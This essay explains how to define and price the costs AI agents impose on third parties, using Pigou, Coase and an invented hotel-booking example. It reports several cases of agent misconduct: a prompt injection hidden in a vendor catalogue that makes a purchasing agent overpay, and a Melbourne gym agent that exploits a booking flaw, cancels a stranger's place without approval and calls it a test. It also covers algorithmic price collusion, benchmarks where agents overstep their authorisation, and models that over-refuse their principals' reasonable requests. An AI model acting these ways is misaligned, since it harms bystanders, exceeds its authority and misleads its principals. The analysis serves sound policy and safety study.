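# Costs that AI agents impose on third parties and shared systems: how to define, measure and price them

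## What an external cost is when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out actions towards a goal a person has set. People and companies use agents to search, compare, book, buy, trade and negotiate. The person or company using the agent bears part of the cost of this activity, but others can bear part of it too. For example, a website may run slower for its other visitors, or a business may pay for servers to answer thousands of questions that never lead to a sale.

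Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to others that the actor neither pays for nor is paid for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the harmful kind as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not fully reflect. The external cost is the amount of that harm, in money or another stated unit. The idea is about a century old and was developed through cases such as factory smoke and straying cattle. AI agents are a new case because the actor is software, which ordinarily owns nothing and works on someone else's behalf.

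### The people around an agent

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the operator is the company that runs the agent as a product or service. A counterparty deals with the agent directly, such as a seller it negotiates with. A third party is anyone else the agent's action affects. Many actions also affect a shared system, which is a resource that many people use and no single agent pays for in full, such as a website, a booking queue or a public database.

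External costs fall on more than just third parties. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents an economic model of agents that work inside a user's account on a platform. It lists the platform, users who do not delegate, and counterparties among those who may bear the risks of automated use.

Lawyers and economists use "third party" differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) follows the law of agency, in which third parties are the people with whom an agent creates legal relations for its principal. Those people are counterparties in the vocabulary above. An economist's third party typically has no particular name in the law of agency, because no one made a contract with them.

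*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manufacturer that lets an agent reorder supplies. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The book counts the manufacturer's lost cash, the rival's lost revenue and any added danger to workers as effects on outsiders, which is too broad. The manufacturer is the principal, so its overpayment is a private loss. The rival's loss is a pecuniary externality, because it comes only through lost sales and is matched by a gain elsewhere. The danger to workers, if the supplies are safety equipment, is the clear external cost.

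### A booking, in numbers

The following example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A traveller asks an agent to find a hotel room through a reservation site. Each request to the site checks one combination of dates, room type and location. More checks find a better match, but each improves it less than the one before. Rooms are plentiful, so the traveller's gain takes nothing from another guest. The traveller pays for the agent's computing through the operator's bill. Each request also uses some of the site's server capacity and delays everyone else trying to book.

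| Invented booking example (US dollars) | 0 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Principal's gain | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Private cost: the agent's computing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cost to the site | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Cost of delay to other users | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| External cost: site plus delay | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Social cost: private plus external | 0 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
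| Principal's gain minus private cost | 0 | **0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70** | **1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80** |
| Principal's gain minus social cost | 0 | **0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10** | **1.00 − 1.40 = −0.40** |

Private cost is what the principal's side pays, and social cost is what everyone pays, including the principal. An agent that serves only its principal sends 100 requests rather than 50, because the principal's net gain is then 80 cents instead of 70. When everyone's costs are counted, 50 requests leave a surplus of 10 cents, and 100 leave a loss of 40.

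The second batch of fifty requests brings the traveller another 20 cents and costs another 10 cents in computing, so it is worth sending for the traveller. It also costs the site and its other users 60 cents, which the traveller is never billed for. The agent is not at fault and has no bad intent. It does what its principal asked, but it overshoots with the second batch because its calculation leaves out the cost to others.

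The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the general form of this argument in *The Economics of Welfare*. Producers invest according to their private return, so they invest too much where it exceeds the return to society. In his central case, A does B a paid service and incidentally harms other people who cannot claim compensation. This closely fits an AI agent, with the operator as A and the principal as B. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game preserve overruns the neighbours with rabbits, and motor cars that wear out the roads. He also listed cases where third parties benefit without paying, such as a lighthouse guiding ships that cannot be charged a toll. An agent's actions can also benefit third parties, and a full account would subtract those benefits from the harm.

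The best number of requests in the table is above zero. At 50 requests the site and its users still bear 60 cents of harm, but stopping altogether would cost the traveller 70 cents, so a ban would lose 10 cents of value. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) quotes the economist Ronald Coase on this principle: "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm." "Best" here means only the largest total value, with a dollar counting the same whoever gains or loses it. Someone who cares who ends up with the money may want more than the largest total.

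### When everyone sends an agent

One agent causes 90 cents' worth of delay, which is too little for anyone to notice when spread over all the other users of a busy site. The problem gets worse when those users also have agents.

Suppose every traveller on the site uses an agent, and the delay each agent causes falls evenly on the other travellers. If every agent sends 100 requests, each traveller gains 80 cents from their own agent and loses 90 cents to the delay from everyone else's, ending up 10 cents worse off than if nobody had used an agent. If every agent sends 50, each traveller comes out 25 cents ahead (70 minus 45). But a traveller who cuts back alone gives up 10 cents of private gain and still suffers the full delay, for a net loss of 20 cents, so nobody cuts back. These figures exclude the site's own costs.

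This is the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly deplete a resource they all need. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to an externality, in which each actor takes a private benefit without paying an appropriate price for the harm to others. Their standard examples are overfishing and traffic. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes the tragedy as the long-studied human counterpart of a failure among agents that work for different organisations. It also warns that populations of agents can deplete a shared resource even when each agent is safe and reliable by itself.

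### Pigou's charge

Pigou saw that improving the contract between A and B would not help, since the harm falls on people outside it. For example, a better subscription plan between the operator and the traveller does nothing for the other users. He proposed that the state tax harmful activities or pay a bounty for beneficial ones, and he cited the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads, as an incomplete use of this principle.

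A Pigouvian charge is a fee per unit of activity equal to the external cost of that unit. In the booking example, each request costs others 1.2 cents (0.3 for the site's servers and 0.9 for delay), so that is the charge. The agent would pay 60 cents for 50 requests and $1.20 for 100. Its principal's net gain would be 10 cents at 50 requests and minus 40 cents at 100, as in the table's last row. The agent therefore sends 50, even though it still considers only its principal's interests. Internalising a cost means making the actor bear it, or at least weigh it.

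According to Ng and colleagues, the charge requires a central authority that knows the unit price of the harm quite accurately and can make those who cause it pay. Faivre and Cen stress that this price is hard to find. The authority must estimate the marginal external cost, which is the harm from one more unit, and a poor estimate either leaves the harm under-priced or discourages worthwhile activity.

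In the booking example, the charge can be set much too low without changing the agent's choice, but only slightly too high. Any charge between 0.2 and 1.4 cents leads the agent to send 50 requests, so an authority that counted the cost to the site's servers but forgot the delay would still get the right result. A charge of 1.5 cents, a quarter too high, would stop the agent from searching at all. Some errors have no effect here because the agent has only three options. An agent that could send any number of requests would respond to smaller errors as well.

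Critics object that a company can simply pay the charge and carry on. For the booking site, that is the intended result, because some requests are worth their full cost. The objection is stronger for harms that nobody should be able to buy the right to cause, and Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit harms such as privacy loss and discrimination. They also warn about where the money goes. At 50 requests the charge raises 60 cents, but the site and its users still lose 60 cents unless the collector passes the money on to them.

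### Coase's bargaining

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that it is a mistake to ask only how to restrain the party that does the damage, because protecting one party imposes a loss on the other. In his example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy three tons a year, three steers destroy six, and a ton is worth $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, he pays $3 in compensation for the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have that steer removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps it. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size.

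The reservation site works in the same way. If the agent has a right to make as many requests as it likes, the site and its users would together pay up to 60 cents to bring the number down from 100 to 50. This would cost the traveller only 10 cents, so they strike a deal. They would pay up to another 60 cents to bring it down to zero, but that would cost the traveller 70, so the bargaining stops at 50. If the site and its users instead have the right to refuse requests, the traveller would pay up to 70 cents for the first 50, which cost the others 60, but no more than 10 cents for the next 50, which would cost them another 60. The two sides again settle on 50 requests, so the law determines who pays whom but not how many requests the agent makes.

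This result depends on the parties knowing who has the right before they trade it, and on bargaining costing little or nothing. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the booking example, cutting requests from 100 to 50 frees 50 cents for all parties to share. If the site bargained alone, it would save 15 cents on servers but have to compensate the traveller for a 10-cent loss, leaving 5 cents to cover the entire negotiation.

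Bargaining gets harder as more parties are involved. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that shrink one another's sales by automating, notes that Coase expected private bargaining to break down among many parties. It adds that even if bargaining were free, each firm would still do better by automating, no matter what the others did, so an agreement among all of them would not hold. The reservation site's users have a similar incentive, since each would like the others to pay for a faster site.

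It is also unsettled who holds the right when an AI agent acts for someone. Zhang and Xu ask whether a user who may do something by hand inside an account may also have software do it, or whether the platform may refuse. In their model, a platform that can refuse freely can protect its systems, but it can also shut an agent out after the user and the agent's provider have invested in making it work, so the user and provider invest too little. Giving the user the right eases that problem, but other people still bear some of the security, privacy and congestion costs. The result is theoretical, with illustrative simulations, and agrees with Coase's conclusion that the starting allocation of rights matters once bargaining is expensive.

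Even where no bargain is possible, Coase's view draws attention to what the injured side could do. Suppose the site could remove the delay by spending 20 cents to answer the agent from a stored copy of its listings. The total at 50 requests would rise from 10 cents to 35. A charge on the agent alone gives the site no reason to do this, because the site would pay for the stored copy, while its users bear the cost of the delay.

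### What changes with AI agents

People have always been able to reload a booking page repeatedly, but the time it takes discouraged them. If a request takes ten seconds and the person values an hour at $18, each request costs them 5 cents, and fifty cost $2.50 for a benefit of 80 cents. Hardly anyone would do it. The agent in the example pays a fifth of a cent per request. Human effort used to limit overuse, crudely and by accident, and delegation removes that limit without replacing it.

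Agents also work in parallel and without rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares its purchasing agent with a clerk. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent repeats the error until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The Gradient Institute likewise finds that none of the failures it studies are entirely new, but that they now happen faster and at greater scale, and people have fewer chances to step in.

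Because AI agents don't tire and can negotiate for almost nothing, they might remove much of the cost of bargaining and make Coase's solution to external costs, in which the parties bargain over them, more practical. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that agents can run thousands of negotiations at once, but also describes how these can fail. For example, an agent with orders to offer a discount only after three refusals will never reach a deal with one that walks away after two. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the hopeful view. It reports work on agents that learn as they go, in which the best joint outcome may be out of reach without property rights, but suitable payments between the agents restore a version of Coase's result.

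Even when negotiation is easy, a site needs to know whom to negotiate with, and it often cannot tell whom an agent acts for. A hundred requests may come from one traveller or from fifty, and the site may not know which. It therefore cannot find out whom to deal with, which is the first item on Coase's list of bargaining costs, and a Pigouvian charge has no identifiable payer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that tying an agent to a human is what allows the law to hold that human accountable for harm the agent causes.

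The people who bear the cost often cannot trace or challenge it either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artefacts in its corpus, but these rarely came with notice to the people affected, an identifier they could cite or a way to challenge what the agent had done. A user of the reservation site who waits longer for a page to load cannot tell that an agent caused the delay, let alone whose agent it was.

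## Telling an external cost from exploitation, collusion and ordinary competition

Someone who traces a loss to an AI agent still has to classify it. An agent can lose a hotel money by finding a regular guest a better room across the street, by lying to the hotel's sales staff, or by slowing down the website where the hotel sells rooms. Finding the better room is ordinary competition, which most people want more of, and fraud laws already deal with the lie. Only the slowdown calls for something like Pigou's charge, and nobody could set that charge from a total that combined all three losses.

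### Four questions to ask of any harm

One test is whether the person harmed took part in the dealing. A hotel that negotiates with an agent can hold out for more money, demand proof or refuse the deal. Another visitor to the reservation site can't do any of this, because nobody asked for their agreement.

One way to tell whether a harm is a by-product or the means by which the agent gains is to ask whether the gain would remain without the harm. If the reservation site had unlimited server capacity, the traveller would still get the better room and nobody would wait, so the delay is a by-product. If the hotel saw through the agent's lie, it would avoid the loss but the traveller would get no discount, so the hotel's loss is the means.

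Collusion requires agents to coordinate, and many agents acting at once is not enough to show that they did. In the invented booking example, each traveller does better by sending 100 requests whatever the others do, so the site can become crowded without coordination. Sellers in a cartel, by contrast, keep their prices up only as long as they expect one another to do the same.

One test is whether a real resource is lost or money only changes hands. Resources include time, server capacity, health and the use of a room that stands empty. If everyone's gains and losses cancel out, money has only changed hands.

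| Case | Did the person harmed take part? | By-product or means? | Did agents coordinate? | Real loss or transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality: requests slow the site for other users | No | By-product | No | Real loss |
| Pecuniary externality: a hotel loses a guest to a rival | No | By-product | No | Transfer |
| Exploitation: an agent lies to a hotel to get a discount | Yes | Means | No | Mostly transfer |
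| Collusion: hotels' pricing agents hold prices up | In the purchase, but not in the agreement | Means | Yes | Mostly transfer, some real loss |

### Lost custom and lower prices

Suppose the traveller would have stayed at the Alder Hotel if the agent had not searched, but in its first fifty requests the agent finds the Birch, which leaves the traveller 80 cents better off. Either hotel makes $30 on a room after the cost of cleaning and service, so the Alder loses $30 and the Birch gains $30. The Alder's loss is a pecuniary externality, because it comes only through lost business and the Birch's gain matches it.

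The hotels' gains and losses cancel out across all parties, so the search still leaves a 10-cent surplus and has an external cost of 60 cents. An authority that also counted the Alder's loss would put the external cost at $30.60 and charge about 61 cents per request instead of 1.2 cents. No agent would search at that price, and hotels would have less reason to improve their rooms.

A fall in prices works the same way. If agents compare hotels so thoroughly that every hotel cuts its price by $5, the hotels lose $5 a room and their guests save $5. Rivals' losses in a simulated market such as CEO Arena also need to be checked for matching gains to others before anyone calls them external costs.

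Very large losses can be mostly pecuniary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a fall of about $1 trillion in the US stock market in 15 minutes. People who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought. The $1 trillion was a fall in share prices that destroyed no factories or farms.

Price changes can, however, destroy resources indirectly. If a firm's collateral loses value, its lender may call in the loan and force a viable business to close. The idle equipment and the months its staff spend looking for work are real losses and count towards the external cost, but the fall in price does not.

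Calling a loss pecuniary does not excuse whoever caused it. The vendor in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* took its rival's sales by hiding instructions in a catalogue page. A court might well punish the vendor for this, even though the rival's loss is a transfer.

### Exploiting the other side of a deal

An agent exploits a counterparty when it gains through deceit, pressure or the counterparty's mistake. Suppose an agent falsely tells a hotel that a rival has offered a room for $80, and the hotel cuts its price from $100 to match. The traveller gains $20 and the hotel loses $20. A genuine rival offer would have had the same result, so adding up gains and losses does not distinguish the two cases. The hotel has a complaint only in the first case, because it agreed to the lower price on false information.

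Lies to a counterparty can still create an external cost, because some of the harm falls on honest people the liar never dealt with. If false claims become common, the hotel may ask every guest for proof of a rival offer, and honest guests spend time supplying it. Hammond and colleagues describe the same process in the used-car market, where a buyer who cannot trust the seller may turn down a good car. The costs they count are lost sales, the effort spent on deceiving people and detecting deception, and the expense of hiring inspectors.

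### Collusion

Collusion generally means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. In a small town, for example, competition holds the price of a hotel room at $100, which just covers the hotels' costs. Ten travellers want a room; eight would pay well over $120, and two would pay $110. The hotels' pricing agents then settle on $120. The eight each pay an extra $20, which transfers $160 to the hotels. The other two stay at home, and each loses the $10 benefit of a room at the old price. The travellers lose $180 in total and the hotels gain $160, so the net loss is only $20.

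A traveller who overpays is a counterparty to the purchase, having seen and accepted the price, but is also an outsider who bears the cost of the hotels' agreement without having a say in it. Economists often describe a cartel's harm to buyers as external to the cartel for this reason, but that label suggests the wrong remedy. A Pigouvian charge reduces an excessive activity, such as sending requests, whereas a cartel has already reduced sales too far. A fee on each room would raise the price above $120 and keep more people at home.

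Agents can collude without exchanging messages and without their developers intending it. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally, which strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to keep prices high. Most of that increase is a transfer from drivers to station owners. The loss to society as a whole is the value of the trips that drivers gave up, less the benefit to everyone else of cleaner air and emptier roads.

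Coordination can also harm people who never bought anything. Hammond and colleagues mention teams of bots that vote down harmless posts on social media. The person who wrote the post is a third party to the bots' arrangement.

### Where harm to outsiders falls in the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, such as unequal information and feedback loops. Harm to outsiders appears under all three headings, and externalities have no category of their own.

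Only the definition of collusion mentions an outsider, since it requires that the agents cooperate at somebody else's expense. But miscoordination can also harm outsiders. In one experiment, two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. They blocked its way in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The patient waiting for an ambulance would bear most of the cost of such a failure, but it counts as miscoordination because the two drivers had the same goal.

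Most external costs also count as conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The restaurants lose business, and other diners can't book tables that will end up empty.

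This definition of conflict is broad enough to include the overuse in the booking example, because all the travellers would be better off if each traveller's agent sent 50 requests instead of 100.

The result changes when one traveller has an agent and everyone else books by hand. Cutting the agent's requests from 100 to 50 would save the others more than it cost the traveller, but the traveller would still lose. Unless the others can compensate the traveller, 100 requests is therefore already on the Pareto frontier and is not a failure under the definition, even though the external cost is $1.20.

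Hammond and colleagues would leave this agent out anyway, because they exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. That limit is sensible for a study of groups, but it excludes the simplest kind of external cost, in which one agent harms bystanders. They come closest to discussing it when they warn that an agent could use binding commitments to "shift risks or costs to others". They also suggest limiting the number of interacting agents in some systems with methods similar to congestion pricing, which is a Pigouvian charge for crowding.

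The taxonomy is better than the four questions at explaining why a harm arises. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because they stem from the agents' incentives. The four questions give no basis for predicting these changes. But knowing that a failure is a conflict does not show who lost or how much. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. That figure measures how often the resource survived, and someone would still have to work out how large the loss from each collapse was and who bore it.

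### The Melbourne gym case

In August 2026 a man in Melbourne, identified only as Andrew, became known for a gym booking made by his AI agent. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was testing OpenClaw, an agent platform that he ran on Anthropic's model Claude. He asked it to get him into a popular class. The agent found a flaw in the interface that programs use to communicate with the gym's booking software, and used it to reserve classes well before booking opened. The article gives the lead time as weeks in one passage and months in another.

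Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a place. It tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, which worked and moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to reverse the change, but it replied that it could not add the person back.

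The person who lost the place took no part in this and is plainly a third party. The agent did not coordinate with any other agent. It is harder to say whether the harm was a by-product. Andrew moved up from fourth only because that person was removed, so the harm was the means of moving him up, even though the agent's message made it sound accidental by calling the cancellation a test.

It is also unclear at first whether a real resource was lost, because the class would hold as many people as before. If one place had come free, the person second on the list would have taken it instead of the removed person, who had been first. If two had, the person third on the list would have benefited. Andrew, who was fourth, would have gained only if exactly three places came free, since with four he would have got in anyway. Whenever at least one place opened up, the removed person would have lost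 a class and, if anyone was left waiting, somebody else would have gained one, in most cases another stranger.

Other people bore costs too. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the loss of fair access to classes among the possible harms to other users. A member who waited for booking to open could find that Andrew already held the place. That too is a transfer, unless he failed to turn up and the place went unused. The gym and its software supplier, as the other parties to the dealing, have to spend staff time finding the flaw, fixing it and answering complaints, and that time is a real resource.

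Coase would also have asked what the injured side could have done. A routine security check on who was cancelling the booking would have prevented the removal. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, says many small businesses have the same gap.

The removal therefore matches no row of the table. It harmed a third party, as an externality does. The gain came from the harm, as in exploitation, and most of the harm was a transfer, as with lost custom. But the loss is not pecuniary, because the agent took the place from a stranger and it did not change hands through a price or a customer's choice.

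### Is it a breach of rights instead?

A critic could object to this accounting and argue that economists should leave harms of this kind to the law of property, contract and computer misuse. Under the gym's rules, the person at the head of the waitlist had a right to that position, and the agent took it away. The critic could compare this to burglary, which nobody calls an externality.

A cost can be external whether or not the actor was entitled to impose it, so the objection fails as a point of definition. In Coase's example, straying steers destroy the same crops whether or not their owner is liable. An act can both breach someone's rights and impose an external cost on them.

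The critic is right about the remedy. The cancellation should be blocked, rather than charged for. Suppose the removed person and the person who got the place each valued the class at $20. The gain would offset the loss, so an authority that looked only at totals would set the charge at zero and leave agents free to cancel strangers' places. A charge of $20 would be little better, because any member who wanted the class badly enough could pay it and remove someone else. A waitlist is meant to ensure that nobody loses a place without giving it up. Faivre and Cen had similar doubts about taxing privacy loss and discrimination.

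Rights determine whether an agent may remove someone from the list at all, but the external cost of a breach is still worth measuring because it shows how much damage the breach does. The removed person is $20 worse off, which is the natural starting point for compensation, whoever is legally liable for it. If members learn that other people's agents can remove them, they may also check the list several times a day or send their own agents to guard their places. That effort is a real loss, and it falls mostly on people whom no agent ever removed.

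### Staying within authorisation

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), the government's cyber security agency, stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. It advised people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users may be involved. That would probably have helped here, since Andrew tried to undo the change. But a principal can only permit an agent to act for them and has no power to give away someone else's place. The person at the head of the list would have lost just as much if Andrew had approved the removal.

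*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents keep to what their principals have authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped, and built 286 tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the assignment. The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of them.

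By design, the score does not take consequences into account. In the paper's opening example, a woman asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some. They were only promotions, so she loses nothing of value, but the agent has still overstepped. The researchers also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm to safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs where it would cause such harm and 20.8 per cent where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than a third of all the overstepping came in tasks without direct harm, so a count of oversteps is a poor guide to how much harm agents do.

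Checking whether an agent overstepped its instructions does not reveal the harm it does within them. A traveller who says "search as widely as you can" has authorised all 100 requests, so the check would miss the entire $1.20 that they cost other people.

### Loyalty to the principal

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent protects its principal against the person it is talking to. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000, and its principal has told it privately that she would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and a disloyal agent reveals it. If the car then sells for $12,000, the buyer pays $3,000 less than the asking price and the seller receives $3,000 less, but nobody outside the deal loses anything.

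In this benchmark, "harm" mostly means failing the principal, which includes refusing the principal's reasonable requests. Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine had harm rates below 20 per cent and three had rates above 50 per cent. Those three rarely gave away secrets, but scored badly because they kept refusing their own principals' requests. An agent that limited its requests to a website to spare other users could lose marks for the same reason.

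One of the benchmark's six categories tests whether the agent keeps other people's information confidential when its principal is, for example, a witness or a mediator. An agent that names the other witnesses to an incident fails, even if it reveals nothing about its principal. That failure can harm someone who never spoke to the agent, so here loyalty to the principal and concern for third parties overlap. The other five categories concern only what the agent does for its principal.

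The booking agent could pass both tests and still send 100 requests. It does only what the traveller asked and never tells a hotel how much the traveller would pay, but a loyal agent keeps searching for as long as its principal gains. Asking the traveller first would not prevent the extra requests. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the principal before finishing (14.0 per cent against 21.6 per cent), but here the traveller gains 10 cents from the second fifty requests and so has good reason to approve them.

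## Deciding whom to count and what to compare with

The external cost of 60 cents for 50 requests in the booking example depends on two choices that someone has to make before collecting data. The first is the scope, which covers whose losses count, how far to follow the chain of effects, and over what period. The second is the baseline, which is the situation to compare the agent's effect with, such as no agent at all or a person doing the same task by hand. Two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether there is a cost if they choose different scopes or baselines.

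### Which losses to include

The 60 cents covers the site and its other users. Counting only the site would give 15 cents, and following the effects further would give more than 60. For example, a visitor who gives up on a slow page may phone a hotel and take up ten minutes of a receptionist's time, which is a real cost. If the visitor books through a rival site instead, the lost commission is a pecuniary externality and adds nothing to the total.

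An authority can also stop tracing the chain of effects when the remaining ones are too small to change a decision. The booking agent still sends 50 requests at a charge of 1.4 cents each, so an authority that has counted costs of 1.2 cents a request can ignore further effects totaling less than 0.2 cents a request.

The period over which costs are counted matters because some losses come late. If an agent places a free hold on a hotel room and never cancels it, nobody loses anything that day, but the room stands empty weeks later. A long period also risks double counting. If a website slowed by agents' traffic buys more servers, the cost of the servers replaces the cost of the delay, so a yearly total should include each cost only for the months when someone bore it.

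Adding the losses together is a further choice. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One picks its victims at random, while the other's victims all come from one poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies differently. People also object more to a policy that is certain to harm one known person than to one that gives everybody a small chance of the same harm, even when the expected totals match. The 90 cents of delay in the booking example could likewise be a fraction of a second for everyone on the site or a long wait for the few people on slow connections, so a report should say who bears the cost as well as how large it is.

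### An expression for expected harm

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers an expression for estimating harm before anything goes wrong:

*Expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation*

P(failure) is the probability that the agent fails, and exposure is the value at risk in the system it affects. Action authority is the scope of what the agent may change without a human. Propagation is the number of further steps the failure passes through before someone catches it. The book sums the product over every party the action reaches.

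In an invented case, the town's hotels are nearly full and the agent places free holds on rooms while it compares them. On 1 trip in 100 it fails to release them, and it tries to hold ten rooms before anyone notices. Half of the holds need a person's approval, which nobody gives, so only five go through and five rooms stand empty. Each empty room costs its hotel $30 and a turned-away guest the $10 benefit of staying there. The book gives no units, so the table treats authority as a share and propagation as a count.

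| Party (invented figures) | P(failure) | Exposure per room | Authority | Propagation | Expected harm per trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotels | 0.01 | $30 | 0.5 | 10 | $1.50 |
| Guests turned away | 0.01 | $10 | 0.5 | 10 | $0.50 |
| Total | | | | | **$2.00** |

If an alarm stops the agent after two attempted holds, propagation falls from 10 to 2 and the total falls to 40 cents, even though the agent fails as often as before. According to the book, the expression is mainly useful for showing that an organisation can choose to reduce authority and propagation without waiting for a more accurate model.

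The book presents the expression as a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data. The factors may also depend on one another, although multiplying them suggests that each can change while the others stay fixed. In another of the book's models, errors build on earlier uncaught errors, so the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. With the book's illustrative setting for this growth, having people review half of an agent's actions cuts expected harm by 65 per cent, assuming that review catches every error.

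A larger gap is that the expression covers only failures. The booking agent that sends 100 requests works as intended, so its probability of failure is zero. The expression therefore gives an expected harm of zero, even though the agent costs other people $1.20. To include this kind of harm, we would have to replace P(failure) with the probability that the agent takes the action, which here is one. The book also acknowledges that some actions benefit outsiders and that a complete account would subtract those benefits.

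### People who have no way to complain

A company that counts only those who complain would miss many third parties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also covers ways affected people could respond.

The researchers examined 63 public documents released since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents with enough detail to show how an agent accesses tools and what controls apply to it, so the sample does not represent agents in general. One main coder marked each feature as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. The paper reports no independent check by a second coder.

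Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties, 15 showed them partially and 18 were unclear. Thirty-seven clearly included records of what the agent did. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. That document was about designing AI that people can contest and did not describe a working agent.

The coding scheme had no separate category for notice or for standing (a recognised right to bring a complaint), so the researchers' conclusion that affected people rarely had either is based on their reading of the documents, not a count. Operators may also have unpublished complaint procedures. Even so, few complaints are weak evidence of low external costs if the people affected don't know that an agent was involved.

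A better starting point is a list of the people the agent could affect, drawn up before it runs. The study recommends that permissions name people as well as resources. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. An airline agent's list would include every passenger on a booking, since cancelling it affects them all even if only one gave the instruction.

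### Four baselines for one search

Even if we count only the costs to the site and its other users, the external cost of 50 requests depends on the baseline. Each request costs them 1.2 cents, no matter who sends it.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Requests in the baseline | Cost to others in the baseline | External cost of sending 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agent and no search | 0 | $0 | **$0.60** |
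| A person doing the same search | 10 | $0.12 | **$0.48** |
| A standard agent | 100 | $1.20 | **−$0.60** |
| Inaction from this step on | 49 | $0.588 | **$0.012**, for the 50th request |

If the baseline is no agent, the cost is the full burden on other people. This figure is the right one for compensation, or for judging whether the search was worth its total cost. The VCG mechanism, a payment rule, makes a similar comparison by removing one participant at a time. But "no agent" is ambiguous, because a traveller without an agent may still search by hand.

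Comparing an agent with a person therefore measures something different, the cost that delegation has added. Someone deciding whether a site should admit agents might want the 48-cent figure, but it rests on a guess that a person would have the patience to make ten requests. A traveller in a hurry might make three, and one planning an expensive trip might make thirty.

The same search counts as a benefit of 60 cents when compared with a standard agent that sends 100 requests. This comparison is useful for choosing between two agents when one of them will certainly run, and CEO Arena's reference policies serve a similar purpose in a simulated market. It would be misleading in an operator's advertising, because the site and its users still lose 60 cents. The figure can also improve when the agent hasn't changed. If the typical agent on the market goes from 100 requests to 200, an agent that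 still sends 100 goes from showing no external cost to showing a benefit of $1.20.

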